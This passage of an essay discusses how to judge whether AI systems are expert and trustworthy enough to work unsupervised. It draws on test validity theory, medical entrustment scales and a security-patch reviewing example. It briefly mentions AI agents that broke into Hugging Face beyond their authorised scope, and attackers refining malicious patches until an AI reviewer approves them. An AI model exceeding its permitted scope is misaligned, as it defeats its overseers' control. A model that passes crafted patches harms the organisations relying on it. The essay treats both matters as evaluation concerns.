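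Critics also objected that the exam is unlike a lawyer's work. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." That is true of human candidates too, yet states have used such exams for generations. The exam tests a small part of what a lawyer needs, and it works for people, as far as it does, because examiners can assume most of the rest. Nearly everyone who passes has been to law school, can remember what a client said last week, and notices when an instruction makes no sense.

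For a machine, each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. One of them failed badly for GPT-4, which scored at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice half but the 15th on the written half, compared with people who passed. The doubts about the essay grading make the exact gap uncertain. An examiner who saw only the multiple-choice score would have expected decent essays, because people who do well on that half generally do well on the other. Today's models would presumably do much better on both halves, but a higher score would not by itself show which of the untested abilities they have.

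### One claim in four steps

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, offers a way to find the weak assumption in a claim. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test. Going from a performance to a decision takes four inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

Take the claim that an AI system can review security patches, which are changes that repair flaws, and decide without supervision whether they are safe to release. Suppose the system's developer reports that it judged 95% of 400 test patches correctly.

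| Step | What has to be true | Evidence needed | A finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A mark means a correct review | Patches whose faults experts have confirmed, and a check of the system's reasons | It rejected faulty patches for irrelevant reasons, or looked up the answers |
| Generalisation | It would score about the same on other patches of the same kind | Many patches in several languages with several types of flaw, and repeated runs | It catches nearly all memory errors but misses a third of login errors |
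| Extrapolation | It does as well on real patches at work | Months of reviewing alongside people who can't see its verdicts | Flaws in patches it approved come to light more often than the test predicted |
| Decision | Letting it work alone is better than the alternatives | Human reviewers' error rates, the cost of a missed flaw, and how fast the company can undo a mistake | A second reviewer would prevent more damage than the review costs |

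The 95% score may not show that the system can tell faulty patches from sound ones. If 380 of the 400 patches were sound, a program that approved everything would also score 95%. The developer has to report how many faulty patches the system missed and how many sound ones it rejected.

To be 95% confident that an AI system misses fewer than 1% of faulty patches, testers need to see it catch about 300 faulty patches without a single miss. If one real patch in 20 is faulty, they would have to collect about 6,000 real patches to get that many. Planting faults takes much less work, but planted faults may be easier to spot than the ones programmers make by accident, so the system may miss more faults in real patches than the test suggests.

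In security, extrapolation also has to account for attackers. An attacker with access to the same AI system can write a patch that looks harmless and revise it until the system approves it. Testing for this would require a trial in which skilled people try to get bad patches past the system, because a test made up of honest mistakes provides no evidence about deliberate deception.

A system that passes all of these tests might still not be fit to work alone, because that also depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose 2% of patches contain a dangerous flaw, the system misses 5% of those flaws, and a second review by a human, at $50 per patch, would reduce the misses to 2%. The review then prevents 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 missed flaws per patch. If a missed flaw costs the company $100,000, the review saves $60 per patch on average and is worth doing. If a missed flaw costs $20,000, the review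 saves only $12, so the company should let the same system work without supervision.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks that the single word "validity" has obscured the difference between whether a score means what people say it means and whether they should use it for a given purpose. Evidence of expertise answers the question about meaning, but a decision to trust someone also depends on the stakes.

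### Trusting a trainee with one task

Medical educators judge competence using entrustable professional activities, which are units of professional work, such as taking a patient's history, that a supervisor can hand over to someone competent enough to do them. Such an activity usually calls for several abilities at once, such as medical knowledge and communication, according to *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities*. The aim, according to ten Cate (2013) in *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities*, is to decide how much supervision a trainee needs, which is more useful to a hospital than a general mark for competence.

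*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* gives a scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. A company could adapt it for an agent that reviews patches:

| Level | Trainee | Patch-reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only observes | Has access to patches but gives no verdicts |
| 2 | Works with a supervisor, or alone with one standing by | An engineer follows each review as it happens |
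| 3 | Works alone, and a supervisor checks everything or only the key points | An engineer checks every verdict, or only those on critical code |
| 4 | Works independently | The company releases what the agent approves |
| 5 | Can teach others | The agent supervises other reviewers |

A trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another, and the level can also change with the case. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a doctor deciding how closely to watch a student take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough, then compares this with the same decision for a 49-year-old man with chest pain. The student is equally good in both cases, but a mistake with the second patient could be fatal. A complete description of an activity therefore lists the risks of failure. It also has an expiry date,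 as in the example for occupational therapists in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*.

Supervisors consider more than ability when they decide whom to trust with work. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* found five themes in 13 publications on these decisions: capability, integrity, reliability, humility (recognising one's limits and asking for help) and agency (taking the initiative). Only capability is expertise in the ordinary sense. *Entrustment Decision Making* (2021) accordingly adds "trusted" to Miller's pyramid as a fifth level, above "does".

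It is doubtful whether all of this can apply to a machine. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, distinguish trusting people from betting on them. An investor can bet on a company without trusting it, because trust requires the belief that the other party means well. A narrower standard is enough for a decision about patches, and someone who doubts that software can mean well may still accept it. Under this standard, a system is fit to be trusted with a task if relying on it is reasonable given its record, the safeguards and the stakes.

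### What tests of skill leave out

Most tests reward right answers and give nothing for admitting ignorance, so they can't show whether a system stops or asks when it should. It would help to give one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and −*k* for a wrong answer. A system with probability *p* of being right then gains by answering only if *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 0, as on most benchmarks, guessing always raises the expected score. When *k* is 9, it does so only if *p* is above 90%. Recognising that a case is beyond one's knowledge is part of expertise, since it takes knowledge of the field to see what is unusual. Stopping at that point is a matter of trustworthiness. According to ICE Blog's *Helping Students Grapple with Mixed Messages*, a 2008 study by Tara Kennedy found that supervisors look for both kinds of quality, including knowledge,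 awareness of one's limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness.

Expertise includes *calibrated confidence*. A reviewer is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. But even perfect calibration may not show which verdicts need rechecking. For example, two reviewers might each judge 90 of 100 patches correctly. One reports 90% confidence every time. The other reports 99% on 80 patches and is right about 79 of them, and reports 55% on the remaining 20 and is right about 11. Both are well calibrated, but the second is far more valuable because nine of the ten mistakes are among those 20 patches, so a colleague knows which ones to recheck.

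*Staying within scope* mainly depends on trustworthiness. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had plenty of skill. Expertise matters when the limits are unclear, for example when a tester must recognise that a server on the client's network belongs to another company. Evaluators can measure whether a system stays within scope, as OpenAI and AISI did, but they should report this separately from the success rate, because averaging the two would let a very capable system make up for unauthorised attacks by solving more tasks.

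*Learning on the job* is also part of expertise, though it shows only over time. *Defining and assessing professional competence* (2002) warns that medical exams may give too little weight to lifelong learning. A junior engineer who hears on Monday why a patch was dangerous should recognise the same problem on Friday. A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so it will repeat the mistake unless someone puts the lesson in its instructions or the harness has a memory that the model uses well. To test this, an examiner could correct an agent and then give it a related task a week later. A fixed model does have one advantage: it doesn't forget or get careless between the test and the job, although this no longer holds once the developer releases a new version.

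*Answering for errors* is a responsibility rather than a skill. A surgeon who makes a mistake may lose their licence, and may have to pay damages and explain to the family what happened. An AI system has no licence or money to lose, so the company that sells or uses it must answer for its errors. An AI system could be expert without anyone being responsible for it, but it would not be fit to work unsupervised.

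### Do machines face a double standard?

People who think machines are held to an unfair standard can point to how little human professionals have to prove. A lawyer who passes the bar may practise for forty years without retaking it. Human reviewers of security patches don't have to prove that they miss fewer than 1% of faults, and most companies don't know how many their reviewers miss. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted. If a company demands near-perfection from an AI reviewer and keeps a worse human one, its customers are less safe. This gives some support to the *Nature* comment's argument that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge people.

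The standard can be the same for people and AI systems even if the evidence needed to show that they meet it differs. Gin and colleagues distinguish presumptive trust, which rests on credentials alone, from grounded trust, which rests on accumulated evidence about the person. Presumptive trust in a newly qualified doctor is reasonable because hospitals have seen how thousands of earlier doctors with the same qualification performed. No comparable record exists for a new AI model that passes the same exam, so its users have to start with evidence about the model itself.

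The unequal treatment sometimes favours machines. American states examine aspiring lawyers' character as well as requiring a bar exam, but the headlines about GPT-4 compared it with them on the exam alone. A beginner who has passed every exam starts work under supervision, whereas a company can give a new model access to all its code on the day of release.

The acceptable rate of harm should be the same for a person and a machine doing the same task. But the machine should have to supply more direct evidence of competence, because a credential is weaker evidence for a machine than for a person. A person who reviews 40 patches a week needs almost three years to get through 6,000, while an agent could do it in days, and the results would apply to every copy of the same system. Confirming that the reviews were right may still take years, since some flaws are slow to surface. Identical copies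 also pose a risk that human reviewers don't pose to the same degree. If thousands of companies use one agent, it will miss the same kinds of flaw at all of them.

### Credentials for single tasks

A credential for an AI system could state what evidence exists and for which task. Some reformers already want this for people. *Entrustment as Assessment* calls for rethinking certification and licensing so that doctors in training can take full responsibility for specific tasks before they fully qualify. It recommends basing these decisions on several sources, such as short observations at work, feedback from colleagues and tests of knowledge. Ten Cate and Taylor (2020) report that nursing, dentistry, pharmacy and other health professions are also interested in entrustable activities.

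Two recent proposals could supply parts of a credential for AI, though neither would certify anything. One is Roig's benchmark, published by Kamiwaza AI in October 2025, which tests routine office tasks such as searching files and querying databases. It randomizes the data and questions so no system gets the same test twice, and normally runs 570 items eight times to measure consistency as well as accuracy. Roig hopes it will become a common standard for businesses. The first version covers only simple tasks and few of the strongest commercial models, and Kamiwaza has an interest in the market it wants to set a standard for.

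Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record for benchmarks of professional work. It lists the activity the test represents, the conditions, what the work must produce for the next person, and which part of that product the score covers. For the patch reviewer, the record would show at once if the grader had checked the verdicts but not the reasons. However, it describes only the test, not how much supervision a system needs.

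Lawmakers in the United States have gone further in medicine. In January 2025 the congressman David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the federal drug regulator had approved or cleared it. A year later, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. On the scale for trainees, the system moves from level 3 to level 4 for one class of drugs at a time.

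The strength of such a credential depends on the number of reviews. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1.2%. That may be good enough for a drug with mild side effects, but it would be too weak for one where a wrong renewal can kill. Similarly, a record that qualifies an agent to approve patches for a photo app might be too weak for a hospital's network.

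AI systems can also change faster than doctors do. A developer can replace the model, the harness or the safety filters overnight, and any of these changes can affect test results. A credential for an AI system would therefore have to name the exact version tested and the permissions it had during the test. Any significant change to the system or its permissions would have to end the credential or trigger a new round of supervised work.
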